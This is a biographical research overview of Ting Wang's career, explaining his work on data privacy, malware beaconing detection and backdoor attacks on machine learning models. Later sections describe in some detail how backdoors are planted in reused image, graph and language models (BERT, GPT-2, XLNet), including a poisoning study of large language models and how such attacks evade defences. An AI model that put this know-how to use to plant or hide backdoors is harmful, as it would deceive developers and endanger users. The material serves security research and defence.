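# Ting Wang: education, career and research in machine learning security

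## Education and early work on data privacy, 2005 to 2011

Ting Wang is a computer scientist who studies the security and privacy of machine learning. He is SUNY Empire Innovation Associate Professor of computer science at Stony Brook University in New York, where he leads the Algorithmic Learning, Privacy, and Security laboratory (ALPS lab). He was previously a research staff member at IBM, then an assistant professor at Lehigh University, and then an associate professor at Penn State. His Stony Brook faculty page, *Ting Wang*, lists three themes in his recent work, which are resistance to malicious manipulation, protection of individual privacy, and decisions that people can interpret. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as *Ting Wang 0006* to distinguish him from at least nineteen other researchers with the same name.

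A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples, such as photographs of road signs paired with the signs' names. Because training is expensive, many developers download a pre-trained model, which someone else has already trained, and build on it. Attackers can make a model fail by altering its inputs or by tampering with the model. An adversarial input is one altered slightly so that an unmodified model gets it wrong. For example, changing a few pixels in a photograph of a stop sign can make the model misclassify it as a speed limit sign. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that appears only on chosen inputs. The input, or pattern in an input, that activates the backdoor is called the trigger, and could be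 a small sticker on the sign. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Poisoning is tampering with a model, its training data or the documents it retrieves so that it later misbehaves.

Wang's early research dealt with databases, computer networks and the privacy of people whose records are included in published statistics.

### Zhejiang and British Columbia

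Wang did his undergraduate studies at Zhejiang University in China, followed by a master's degree in Canada and a doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech). His Stony Brook University biography omits the master's degree. Rachel Pottinger, a database researcher at the University of British Columbia, lists a Ting Wang among her master's students from 2005 to 2006 in *Curriculum Vitae for Faculty Members* (Pottinger, 2025). The name is so common that this entry alone would prove little, but the university also holds a master's thesis by a Ting Wang on a system called SeMap, and the last entry in the publication list that ALPS Lab keeps for him is a paper on SeMap by Wang and Pottinger.

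*SeMap* deals with an old problem in data management. Two organisations store similar information in databases with different schemas, which set out the names of the tables and fields and how they relate. Anyone who wants to combine the databases must first work out which element of one schema corresponds to which element of the other. Software for this existed by the mid-2000s, but it mostly looked for equivalents. In *SeMap*, Wang gave the example of a field called "TA" (teaching assistant) in one schema and "grad TA" in another. A typical matching tool might treat the two as equivalent, although a graduate teaching assistant is only one kind of teaching assistant. A search for graduate assistants in the combined data can then bring back undergraduates as well.

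The system refines the rough list of correspondences that existing tools produce. It first gathers several kinds of evidence about what the elements mean, then selects the set of matches that is best overall rather than deciding each pair separately. Finally, it labels each selected match with one of four relationships: "Equivalent", "Is-a" (the teaching assistant case), "Has-a" (one thing contains another) or the looser "Associates". Wang meant the result to work across different data models, hence "generic" in the thesis title, and he built a prototype to test its accuracy. Wang and Pottinger's paper appeared in 2008 at the Extending Database Technology conference in Nantes. By then Wang had moved to Atlanta.

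### The doctorate at Georgia Tech

Wang worked under Ling Liu at Georgia Tech and finished his doctorate in May 2011 with a thesis called "Data Analytics for Networked and Possibly Private Sources". The thesis is about how to combine data from many separate but correlated sources, and how to protect people's privacy while keeping the analysis useful. These problems are related because the correlations that help an analyst reconstruct an event from scattered reports can also be used to infer private details about a person from scattered statistics.

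Wang's work on the first question grew out of four summer internships at IBM with Dakshi Agrawal and Mudhakar Srivatsa. Srivatsa was a near contemporary of Wang's from the same group at Georgia Tech. The title page of his 2007 thesis, *Security Architecture and Protocols for Overlay Network Services*, also lists Liu as adviser.

Wang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2009) studied the alarms, alerts and measurements that a communication network produces when something breaks. If one router fails, its neighbours report lost connections almost at once, and devices further away report timeouts some seconds later. The operator sees hundreds of messages, most of them about symptoms. *Learning, indexing, and diagnosing network faults* proposed recognising the fault by a signature that combines how the events unfold over time with how the machines reporting them connect to one another. The connections help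 distinguish faults that produce similar bursts of alarms in different parts of a network, while the timing preserves the order in which the trouble spread.

The method first uses a learning algorithm to extract signatures from past event records, which are noisy because unrelated alarms occur at the same time. It then stores the signatures in an index organised by space and time, so that it can quickly compare incoming events with them while the network is running, without checking every signature. Wang and his co-authors tested the approach in experiments and suggested that the same kind of signature could be used for social and information networks.

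ALPS Lab marks this paper as "Integrated as key technology in IBM big data products". This is the laboratory's own description and names no product, so it is evidence that IBM adopted the work, but not of how widely it was used. The same four authors then modeled patterns in monitoring data more generally. Each machine in a network observes only nearby events as they happen. In *Spatio-temporal patterns in network events*, Wang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2010) looked for patterns that connect these local observations, such as one fault setting off a cascade of others. The paper was a finalist for the best paper award at the 2010 CoNEXT conference on computer networking.

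Alongside this work, Wang researched privacy with Liu. Several of their papers study how a person can ask a phone service for something nearby without revealing exactly where they are, and how to offer such services on a road network. Others concern what Wang and Liu called proximity privacy. Butterfly is the most fully developed of these projects, with a full account of its attack, defence and tests.

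### Butterfly and output privacy

A hospital, shop or website may want to publish which symptoms, purchases or page visits often occur together in its records. Finding these combinations is called frequent pattern mining. The usual protection is to publish only combinations that many people share. A combination's count appears only if at least C records contain it, where C is called the minimum support.

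The weakness is that anyone can combine published counts to work out one that was withheld. In a constructed example, 20 people have symptom a, 12 have a and b, 10 have a and c, and 4 have all three. The publisher releases every count of 4 or more and withholds the rest. Anyone can still calculate how many people have a without b or c by subtracting the 12 and the 10 from the 20, then adding back the 4 people who were subtracted twice. The result is 20 - 12 - 10 + 4 = 2, a count the publisher would have withheld.

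Wang and Liu's *Butterfly*, presented at the International Conference on Data Engineering in 2008, showed how patterns that match very few patients can reveal private information. In its example, Alice knows that Bob has symptoms a and b but not c. From the hospital's published patterns, she works out that only one patient fits that description and that this patient also has symptom d. The patient must be Bob, so she learns that he has d. If other medical data link this combination of symptoms to a rare disease, she can also infer that Bob may have that disease.

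Much of the privacy research of the time altered the raw records before analysis. Wang and Liu called this input privacy and argued that it does not solve the problem. Such methods try to preserve the results that the original data would have given, since otherwise the results are worthless, but anything someone could deduce from those results can then still be deduced. Butterfly protects output privacy, which means that the published results themselves do not reveal facts about individuals.

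The problem is harder when the data arrive as a stream and the publisher keeps releasing new counts for the most recent records, called a window. Two windows can each be safe alone but reveal a secret when combined. In the paper's example, with a threshold of 4, the first window has 8 records containing c, 6 containing a and c, 6 containing b and c, and 4 containing all three. The subtraction gives 8 - 6 - 6 + 4 = 0, so nobody is exposed. One record later, the first three counts are 8, 5 and 5, and the count for all three is not published because it has dropped below the threshold. From the second window alone, an attacker knows only that the missing count lies between 2 and 5. But an attacker who can establish that it fell by one since the last release knows that it is 3. The subtraction then gives 8 - 5 - 5 + 3 = 1, which exposes the one person whose record contains c but neither a nor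 b.

Butterfly adds a small random whole number, positive or negative, to every count before publication, without searching for leaks. Statistical agencies had tried since the 1970s to find every such leak and suppress the counts that cause it. Wang and Liu rejected that approach for streams because the number of subtractions to check can grow exponentially with the number of items, the publisher would have to keep all its past releases, and deleting counts degrades the output.

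This works because errors accumulate. In the constructed example, let each count shift by -1, 0 or +1 with equal chance. Here are two possible releases:

| Group | True count | One release | Another release |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| a and b | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| a and c | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| a, b and c | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| a without b or c, by subtraction | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Each published number is off by at most one, but the attacker's answer is 5 in one case and 0 in the other. The subtraction gives the right answer in only 19 of the 81 combinations of shifts. Longer deductions are right less often, because isolating a group by three further symptoms instead of two takes eight counts, each with its own error.

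Wang and Liu measured both the accuracy of the published counts and the privacy of the hidden group as squared error relative to the true value. With shifts of at most one, each count has a variance (the average squared error) of 2/3. For the published count of 20, the relative error is 2/3 divided by 20 squared, or about 0.002; for the count of 4, it is about 0.04. The attacker's estimate combines four counts, so its variance is 8/3, and because the true value is only 2, its relative error is about 0.67. The noise therefore barely affects the large counts but obscures the small hidden group. Letting the shifts range from -2 to +2 triples all of these errors, so any gain in privacy brings a proportional loss of accuracy.

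How much it costs depends on the distance between two thresholds. Let K be the largest group size that counts as too revealing, σ² the variance of the noise and β its bias, meaning any average tendency to push a count up or down. A publisher who wants the relative error of published counts to be at most ε, and that of the attacker's estimates to be at least δ, must satisfy

σ² + β² ≤ εC² and σ² ≥ δK²/2.

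The accuracy and privacy requirements can both hold only if ε/δ is at least K²/(2C²), so protection takes little accuracy away when published groups are much larger than sensitive ones. In their tests, Wang and Liu set C to 25 and K to 5, so the minimum ratio was 0.02. At the strictest privacy setting they tried, δ = 1, their formulas shift counts by up to six in either direction. A true count of 25, right at the threshold, might therefore appear as anything from 19 to 31, while the same shift would hardly matter for a count of 500.

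If the publisher drew new noise for an unchanged count in every window, an attacker could average many releases to recover the true count, so Butterfly repeats the old noisy value until the true count changes. This leaks a little information, because when a published number changes, an observer can conclude that the true count changed too. An attacker could also use the fact that real counts must be consistent with one another. Wang and Liu answered that deciding whether any database fits a given set of ranges is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently, but an attacker can still check four counts by hand. Their guarantee also concerns the average error. In the first release above, an attacker who knows that no count moved by more than one can tell that the true figure is between 1 and 9, and therefore that at least one such person exists.

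Random shifts also damage the ranking, which many users care about more than exact counts. Two products bought 30 and 31 times can easily change places. One version of Butterfly therefore gives all combinations with the same count the same shift, and biases neighbouring counts away from each other so that they overlap less. Finding the best biases exactly is computationally hard, so Wang and Liu used an approximation that compares each count with only a few neighbours; two or three were enough on their data. Another version preserves ratios by making each bias proportional to the count, and a third mixes the two approaches.

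They tested the basic scheme and these variants on a few months of clicks from an online shop and several years of sales records from electronics retailers. For 100 consecutive windows, they ran the attack, found every small group it exposed, and measured how far off the attacker's estimates would be after the noise was added. All the versions kept average privacy above the required level and average loss of precision below the permitted level. The ranking version preserved rankings best but preserved ratios less well than plain unbiased noise, because pulling close counts apart distorts their proportions. A mixture with a weight of 0.4 on ranking came second on both measures. The schemes added very little computing time compared with the mining itself.

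Wang and Liu extended the work into a journal article, *Output privacy in data mining*, which presents a general model of how an attacker draws such inferences and adds tests on synthetic data. It appeared in *ACM Transactions on Database Systems* in March 2011, two months before Wang completed his doctorate and shortly before he returned to IBM, this time as a research staff member.

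## IBM and Lehigh: from network security to attacks on reused models, 2011 to 2019

Wang joined IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, where he worked on detecting infected computers in company networks. He then became an assistant professor at Lehigh University in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, where he turned to studying attacks on machine learning models.

The dates of Wang's posts at IBM and Lehigh are approximate. An online aggregator puts him at IBM from 2011 to 2015, but his official biography at Stony Brook University mentions neither IBM nor Lehigh. An IBM patent by Hu, Jang and colleagues (2017), *Detection of Beaconing Behavior in Network Traffic*, lists Wang as an inventor from White Plains, New York, and its March 2015 filing date fits the aggregator's dates. He was probably at Lehigh by 2016, since csauthors, an index of computer science publications, dates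 his first paper with the Lehigh student Xinyang Zhang to that year.

### Infected machines in company networks

Wang's main collaborators at IBM included the security researchers Xin Hu, Jiyong Jang and Marc Stoecklin. An attacker who has infected an office computer usually wants to keep communicating with it, to send instructions or collect stolen data. The group looked for traces of this communication in network records.

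*Scalable analytics to detect DNS misuse for establishing stealthy communication channels* (2016) is about detecting malware that misuses the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. A company could block malware that always contacted the same name at the same address, so some attackers use a formula that generates a long series of names. The malware tries them in turn, and the attacker needs to register only one. Others keep the name but constantly change the address behind it, which is called fast-fluxing. To detect either method, a company has to analyse millions of DNS queries and replies over long periods. Wang and his co-authors presented two algorithms for this and explained how to divide the work among many computers.

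### BAYWATCH

Company firewalls normally block connections that start outside the network, so malware on an infected computer has to connect to the attacker's server from inside. It does this repeatedly, often on a timer, because new instructions may be ready at any time. Security researchers call this beaconing.

Hu, Jang and colleagues (2016) explained in *BAYWATCH* why regular contact is hard to spot. Many innocent programs also make contact on a timer, for example to check for updates, and malware authors vary the timing to disguise it. The intervals also differ widely, so a beacon sent every few seconds shows up only in detailed records, while one sent every few hours shows up only over days or weeks. BAYWATCH uses eight successive filters to remove innocent regular traffic and leave a short list of suspicious cases for people to investigate.

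Five of the paper's seven authors, including Wang, described a closely related method in the 2017 patent, though its stages do not match the eight filters one for one. The system first records which computer contacted which destination, and when. It discards destinations on a list of known safe sites, then stores the remaining times at several levels of detail, such as by the second for one day and by the minute for several weeks. The coarser versions record only whether there was any contact in each interval, which makes months of traffic manageable.

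Next, the system looks for regular cycles in the contacts using a Fourier transform, which breaks a series of events into cycles and measures the strength of each. Even random contacts produce some weak cycles. To measure how strong a cycle can get by chance, the system shuffles the contacts in time, which keeps their number but destroys any pattern. It then keeps only the cycles in the real record that are stronger than the strongest one in the shuffled versions.

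A further check, autocorrelation, compares the record with a copy of itself shifted in time. If a laptop contacts a server every 10 minutes for a day, it makes 144 contacts, and nearly all of them line up with the original when the copy is shifted by 10 minutes. If the 144 contacts came at random minutes instead, only about 14 would line up. The test tolerates some gaps, which matters because people switch their computers off and malware may stop contacting the server for hours.

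These steps find regular traffic, most of which may be harmless, so the system ranks the results. Half of the initial score comes from the autocorrelation and half from the share of gaps between contacts that match the detected period. In the patent's example, the gaps are 2, 5, 3, 5, 10, 5, 5 and 3 seconds. Four of the eight match a period of 5 seconds, so the share is 0.5. The score then goes up if the gaps vary little or if the destination's name looks like random letters, which the system checks by comparing its three-letter sequences with those in popular domain names. The score goes down if many computers in the company contact the same destination.

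An update server that thousands of employees' computers contact therefore ranks lower, while a server with a garbled name and only one regular visitor ranks higher. These clues can mislead, since a small supplier's update server could look suspicious and an attacker could use a busy website with a readable name. Under the patent, an administrator reviews the ranking and decides whether to isolate a machine.

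Hu and colleagues tested BAYWATCH on five months of records from a corporate web proxy, a server that handles and logs employees' web traffic. The records held more than 30 billion events from over 130,000 devices, or roughly 1,500 events per device per day. The researchers concluded that the system reliably exposed malicious beaconing that traditional security tools may overlook. Nobody has a complete list of infected machines on a live network, so confirming the system's detections is easier than counting the infections it missed.

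Shabtai and colleagues (2020) later tested their own detector, MORTON, against BAYWATCH and another system on company DNS logs. MORTON was about as accurate at detecting beaconing, but better at detecting more sophisticated communication by infected machines. BAYWATCH's own large test, however, had used web proxy records instead of DNS logs. IBM also continued to develop the idea and filed a follow-up patent in May 2016, *Methods and systems for improving beaconing detection algorithms* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2019). Wang is among the inventors.

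Wang also did research outside security in these years. In "Quantifying Herding Effects in Crowd Wisdom" (2014), he, Dashun Wang and Fei Wang studied how earlier ratings influence later ones. If customers see a high average before they rate a product, their ratings are no longer independent judgements, and the average becomes a less reliable guide to quality.

### The turn to machine learning security at Lehigh

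At Lehigh, Wang worked closely with two students, Yujie Ji and Xinyang Zhang. He also began a long collaboration with Shouling Ji of Zhejiang University, Wang's former university. Some of the work continued his interest in privacy. In 2018 he, Ningfei Wang and Shouling Ji won the best paper award at AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, for a study on identifying the author of an anonymous program. Programmers have habits, as writers do, and the study combined clues in the code with clues in how the program behaves when it runs. Such a method could help trace whoever wrote a piece of malware, but it could also expose a programmer with good reason to remain anonymous.

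Ji, Zhang and Wang published "Backdoor Attacks against Learning Systems" in 2017, and it won the best paper award at the IEEE Conference on Communications and Network Security. It examined the danger of building a system on a pre-trained model from an untrusted source. The attacker in the paper had access to both the data used to build the original model and the data the developer used to adapt it, which few real attackers would have. The group's preprint "Modular Learning Component Attacks", from the same year, treated models as interchangeable parts of larger systems. In 2018 the group, now with Shouling Ji and Xiapu Luo of Hong Kong Polytechnic University, showed that an attack could work with far less knowledge.

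### Model-reuse attacks

In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) first measured how common model reuse was. They searched 16,167 active machine learning projects from 2016 on GitHub for five popular image models and found at least one of them in 2,220 projects (13.7%). The true share of projects that reused models was presumably higher, since the search covered only these five.

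Many of these systems have two main parts. A feature extractor turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers that describes it. A classifier then uses the list to choose a category. The extractor is usually larger and harder to train, so developers download one, attach a small classifier and fine-tune the result, which means training it further on their own examples. An extractor trained on everyday photographs can become part of a skin cancer screening system this way.

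The attacker publishes a tampered extractor, for instance as a variant or update of a popular model. They choose a trigger in advance, such as a photograph of their own face, and the wrong answer they want, such as another person's name. They also need one example of that answer, which could be a photograph of the other person from social media. They can change the numbers inside the extractor but leave its overall design alone, because a developer could easily notice a change there.

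The attackers do not know which classifier the developer will add, how many categories there will be, or how and on what data the developer will fine-tune the system. They also cannot alter inputs once the system is in use, so the trigger is an ordinary photograph with no sticker or other added pattern. Because a camera never captures the same image twice, the attack also has to work on slightly noisy or blurred versions of the photograph.

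The tampering makes the extractor produce nearly the same description for the trigger as for the example of the desired answer. The classifier then works correctly, but from a false description. Ji and colleagues suggested that the choice of classifier matters little because most classifiers are simple. If the description moves towards another category, the answer tends to do so too.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss this because the trigger is almost certainly not among the inputs they sample. Large models have tens of millions of adjustable numbers, enough to treat one input as a special case while hardly affecting the rest. In the face verification test, for example, the genuine system got about 490 of 5,000 photographs wrong, and the tampering changed its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, or about 15 photographs. Training the same model twice can produce a difference of that size by chance.

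The team built four systems from published designs and attacked each one. Three of them sort inputs into categories:

| System | Examples for fine-tuning and testing | Accuracy of genuine system | Attack success rate | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 3,239 images of skin lesions | 77.2% | 98% | 0.3 |
| Speech recognition | 4,684 recordings of spoken digits | 82.2% | 96% | 0.6 |
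| Face verification | 25,000 photographs of 500 people | 90.2% | 97% | 0.3 |

Each success rate comes from 100 randomly chosen triggers. When an attack worked on the original trigger, it also worked on all the noisy versions the team tried. These figures come from the most favourable settings, and a poor choice reduced the success rate to 67% for faces and 76% for skin images.

Fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor. In the skin cancer system, the success rate levelled off at around 96% however long the team continued training. Changing the classifier had more effect, with success rates of 99%, 94% and 80% for three other designs, and 73% of the tampered extractors worked with all of them. The team also planted ten triggers in a single skin cancer model. All ten worked in 90% of attempts, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.2 points, so a developer would have been more likely to notice.

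The fourth system steers a car. It combines the results of three extractors, one each for the left, centre and right cameras, to predict the angle of the steering wheel. The team tampered with one of the three extractors and used only the centre camera's image as the trigger. The squared error of the predicted angle was 0.22 on scenes containing the trigger, about 12 times the genuine system's average of 0.018. When the team tampered with all three extractors and the attacker had the images from all three cameras, the error rose to 0.67.

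The steering attack was also harder to hide. In the version with one tampered model, the average error on other scenes differed from the genuine system's by 0.0035. This is nearly a fifth of the genuine system's error, though Ji and colleagues considered it small. The tests used recorded images and steering angles, so they measured wrong predictions, not how a moving car would behave.

### Possible defences

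A publisher can attach a digital signature to a model so that developers can detect any later changes. Ji and colleagues cited a 2017 report that many public models did not match their published checksums, the short codes used to verify a download. They worried about the time needed to check files of several gigabytes. They also pointed out that converting a model for another type of computer changes its numbers slightly, so a publisher would have to sign a separate copy for each platform. File size seems the lesser obstacle, because people routinely verify other large downloads. More fundamentally, a signature identifies the publisher but does not prove that the publisher is honest.

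For models from unknown sources, developers would have to look for the tampering itself, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Ji and colleagues suggested, but did not test, checking the developer's own examples for any whose extracted features are very different from those of similar examples, which could indicate a trigger nearby. This works only if the examples include something close to the trigger, and the developer does not know what the trigger is.

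They tested whether adding random noise to the extractor's numbers would disrupt the attack. In the skin cancer system, the smallest amount of noise left the attack's success rate at 97%. The largest reduced it only to 88% and lowered the system's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

Using a smaller model did not solve the problem either. The team removed a quarter and then half of the face extractor's filters, the units that detect patterns, and retrained it. As the model shrank, the attack became less successful, but the system also became less accurate. At one setting, the attack's success rate was 28% higher on the full-size model than on the half-size one, and the system's accuracy was 13.3% higher.

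## The NSF CAREER award and the Penn State years, 2019 to 2023

Wang moved from Lehigh to Penn State in 2019. Penn State's *New faculty join College of IST as enrollment continues to grow* lists him as an assistant professor, one of eleven people joining the College of Information Sciences and Technology for the 2019-20 academic year. Penn State promoted him to associate professor on 1 July 2022.

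Most of Wang's best-known work from these years belongs to one project, which continued the Lehigh research on the dangers of building on other people's models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the project with a CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty who combine research and teaching.

### Trustworthy Machine Learning from Untrusted Models

According to the abstract on Penn State's *CAREER* page, Wang's project, "Trustworthy Machine Learning from Untrusted Models", was meant to counter backdoor attacks through third-party models. He proposed four pieces of work. He would establish what these attacks need to succeed and what patterns they share. He would build tools to detect backdoors, identify their triggers and strengthen the affected models. He would also develop a single theory of tampered models and adversarial inputs, and build a testbed where researchers could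 try out attacks and defences.

The abstract is also Wang's clearest statement on policy. In it, he attributed the security problem partly to "a lack of standardization, regulation, and verification of third-party ML models". He proposed technical remedies and "more principled practices" among the people who build and run these systems, but no particular rule or regulator.

For the teaching part of the grant, Wang promised to bring the research into undergraduate and graduate courses and to raise public awareness. *CAREER* (Wang, 2022), a poster for a meeting of NSF grant holders in June 2022, lists two new courses, "Adversarial Machine Learning" and "Machine Learning Security", as well as teaching modules for outreach programmes at Lehigh and Penn State.

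Lehigh held the CAREER award first. A copy of the National Science Foundation (NSF) record on the website Grantome lists $98,551 for Lehigh under award number 1846151, and a second NSF record lists $199,713 for Penn State under number 1953893. Penn State's *CAREER* entry for October to December 2019 also shows $98,551. The amount and dates match Lehigh's, so this is probably the same money. The two awards total $298,264, but the final total may be higher because NSF often pays grants in instalments. Penn State gives the project's end date as 31 December 2023, while the NSF record gives 30 September 2024. Wang's departure for Stony Brook may explain the difference.

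### Altering the input and the model together

The theory came first, in *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019), which examined what happens when an attacker alters both a model and its input. Researchers had mostly studied these attacks separately, but the paper treated them as two ways to get the same result. For example, an attacker who wants a skin cancer screening system to misread one particular photograph can alter the photograph or tamper with the model. Somebody may notice the change to the photograph, and a tampered model may make mistakes on other photographs, which somebody may also notice. Wang was the senior author, and the paper appeared at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in 2020.

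They wrote the attacker's problem as one quantity to make as small as possible:

ℓ(x; θ) + λℓ_f(x) + νℓ_s(θ)

Here x is the altered input and θ is the set of numbers inside the model. The first term measures how far the model's answer is from the one the attacker wants. The second measures how much the input has changed, and the third how much the model's behaviour on other inputs has changed. The attacker chooses the weights λ and ν. A very large ν rules out tampering with the model, leaving an ordinary adversarial input, while a very large λ leaves a pure attack on the model. A backdoor is between these two extremes because it needs both a trigger in the input and a tampered model.

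The best changes to the input and to the model depend on each other, so the method alternates between them. It adjusts the pixels in small steps against the current model, then retrains the model on the original data mixed with copies of the altered image, and repeats. It usually converged in fewer than 20 rounds.

Pang and colleagues tested the method on images of everyday objects, skin lesions and traffic signs. For each set of images, they picked 1,000 targets, assigned each a random wrong answer and required the model to give that answer with 90% confidence. On traffic signs, tampering with the model alone lowered its accuracy on other images by an average of 0.27 percentage points. Also altering the target image, by 5% of what an attack on the image alone would need, reduced that damage by almost half. Conversely, on one set of everyday objects, accepting a tenth of the damage to the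 model reduced the necessary change to the image by 37%.

Pang and colleagues explained this geometrically. A model divides all possible images into regions, one for each category. Tampering with the model makes the boundary of a region bulge outward until the region includes the target, and any other image inside the bulge changes category too. If the attacker first moves the target part of the way towards the boundary, a shallower bulge is enough, and the volume of a bulge shrinks much faster than its height. They modelled the bulge as the cap of a sphere. Halving the height of a shallow cap reduces its volume to about a quarter in three dimensions and about one thirty-second in nine.

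An image has thousands of dimensions, one for every pixel value. Taken literally, the formula predicts that a 5% change to the image would remove nearly all the damage, but in the traffic sign test such a change removed about half. The geometry explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

Combining the attacks also makes them stronger. In the skin cancer test, the team limited both the change to the image and the damage to the model to a fifth of what each attack would need by itself. Altering only the image gave an average confidence of about 0.25 in the wrong diagnosis, and tampering only with the model gave about 0.4. Doing both gave more than 0.8. Some gain was expected because the combined attack makes both changes, but this result exceeds the sum of the two separate figures.

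This matters for defence because most detectors examine either the input or the model. On a set of photographs in 20 categories, a check on the model caught an attack that altered only the model 63% of the time. As the attacker altered the model less and the image more, that rate fell to 44%, while the detection rate of one check on the images rose from 17% to 53%. An attacker can look for a balance at which neither check is reliable. On the set of small everyday photographs, one such balance held the detection rates of three methods to 29%, 43% and 29%.

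The team also tried adversarial training, a standard defence in which the developer retrains a model on adversarial inputs labelled with the right answers. On skin lesions, ordinary adversarial inputs then succeeded less than 40% of the time, but the combined attack succeeded almost 80% of the time while changing the image about a thirtieth as much. The combined attack has a large advantage, though, because the victim has already installed the attacker's model.

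### TrojanZoo

By 2020 researchers had published many backdoor attacks and defences but had tested them with different triggers, models and data, so the results were hard to compare. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built TrojanZoo, the testbed that the CAREER plan had promised, and released its code. The version they published in 2022 contains 8 attacks, 14 defences, 6 measures of how well attacks work and 10 of how well defences work. It covers only image classification.

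The comparison used all 8 attacks and 12 of the defences. For every setting, the team made 10 backdoored models and tested each on 100 pairs of images, with and without the trigger. The table gives results for five defences that try to disable a backdoor without first detecting it. BadNet, a simple attack that retrains a model on images bearing a fixed trigger, succeeded 93.3% of the time without any defence. The joint attack, from *A Tale of Evil Twins*, succeeded every time. The images fall into ten categories, so chance would produce a success rate of about 10%.

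| Defence | What it does | BadNet success afterwards | Joint attack success afterwards | Accuracy lost by a clean model, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Averages the answers for noisy copies of the image | 92.8% | 100.0% | 0.3 |
| Down-upsampling | Shrinks the image and enlarges it again | 91.1% | 99.8% | 4.0 |
| Manifold projection | Rebuilds the image to look more like ordinary ones | 87.3% | 84.0% | 11.2 |
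| Fine-pruning | Removes rarely used units of the model, then fine-tunes it | 10.4% | 73.1% | 0.1 |
| Adversarial retraining | Retrains the model on adversarial inputs | 10.1% | 10.3% | 11.1 |

Only adversarial retraining stopped both attacks, but it lowered accuracy by 11 points from the clean model's 95.4%, more than tripling the mistakes. Adversarial retraining also did much better here than in the earlier skin cancer test, which shows that a defence's results depend on the data and on how the attacker uses the method. Fine-pruning barely lowers accuracy and works well on BadNet, which relies on units that ordinary images seldom use. The joint attack adjusts the whole model, so removing the idle units leaves most of the attack in place.

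Detection was just as uneven. The STRIP method blends each incoming image with a clean one and flags it if the model's answer hardly varies, because a strong trigger dominates the blend. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean images, STRIP caught 99% of the joint attack's triggers but only 7% of BadNet's. NeuralCleanse instead inspects the model for a category that any image can be moved into with a suspiciously small change. It detected BadNet but missed the joint attack. ABS, which looks for individual units with an abnormal influence on one category, detected both.

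A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect would therefore want several defences at once. Even these may not stop an attacker who knows which ones are in use, since Pang and colleagues found that attackers could adapt to get past most of the defences individually. Wang's 2022 poster accordingly proposed combining defences and checking a system both before developers install a model and while the finished system runs.

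The testbed also supported the first part of the CAREER plan, on what backdoor attacks need and have in common. A single-pixel trigger was often enough, and the joint attack succeeded 99.7% of the time using one. For a mostly transparent nine-pixel trigger, scattering the pixels at random instead of arranging them in a square raised BadNet's success rate from 72.4% to 97.6%.

To look for a pattern common to the attacks, the team compared the units that respond most strongly to clean images with those that respond most strongly to the trigger. They scored the difference from 0, for identical sets, to 1, for sets with nothing in common. An untampered model scored 0.03, while models carrying the six measured attacks scored between 0.54 and 0.65. This gap is a useful clue for a defender, but calculating the score requires a sample of the trigger, which the defender normally lacks.

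In the 2018 work on model reuse, fine-tuning did little to remove a backdoor. TrojanZoo complicates that result by showing that a backdoor's survival depends heavily on how the attacker made it. Fine-tuning the entire model cut BadNet's success rate from 72.4% to 30.4%, while the joint attack still succeeded 88.7% of the time.

The team also planted backdoors in models trained on one collection of photographs and then adapted the models to a simpler collection. BadNet still worked 77% of the time, but the joint attack's success rate fell to 14.3%, close to chance. Pang and colleagues suggested that the strongest attacks fit their training data too closely to carry over. Developers usually download a pre-trained model to use it on different data, so the attack that looks most dangerous in the main tests could be a poor choice for the situation the CAREER project was about.

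### Text and graphs

TrojanZoo deals only with images, but by 2020 developers were also reusing language models, which learn from large amounts of text, and fine-tuning them for jobs such as flagging abusive comments. To examine the danger of this reuse, Xinyang Zhang, Zheng Zhang, Shouling Ji and Wang planted backdoors in three models then in wide use, BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, and tested them on abusive comment detection, question answering and text completion. Their paper, *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020), appeared the following year at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy.

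A stray word in a sentence looks odd to any reader, unlike a sticker on a road sign, which can look like vandalism. The team therefore let the attacker choose a combination of ordinary words as the trigger. For instance, the backdoor might respond only when two particular words appear together, so that a person who uses one of them by chance doesn't set it off. The attack then generates a fluent sentence that contains the words and fits the surrounding text.

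That attack requires the victim to accept a finished model from the attacker. Later research examined an easier route, in which the attacker only places documents where a developer will collect them as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The main backdoor tested only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the figure may not hold for more complicated behaviour.

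Wang's group also studied backdoor attacks on graph neural networks, which are models that learn from graphs. A graph is a set of points, or nodes, joined by links. It can represent a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as links, or the accounts in a social network. *Graph Backdoor* (2020), by Zhaohan Xi, Ren Pang, Ji and Wang, described what they believed to be the first backdoor attack on these models. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021.

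The trigger is a small group of connected nodes that the attacker inserts into a graph. An image attack can use the same sticker on every sign, but a fixed pattern of nodes might stand out in one graph and blend into another, so Xi and colleagues trained a separate program to design a trigger for each graph. As in the 2018 work, the attacker doesn't need to know what the developer will build on top of the model.

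The attack can make a model misclassify a whole graph or single nodes within one. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that when the targets are nodes, the attacker aims to misclassify every node within K links of the trigger, where K is the number of layers in the graph neural network, because each layer passes information one link further. In a two-layer network, these nodes are the trigger's neighbours and their neighbours.

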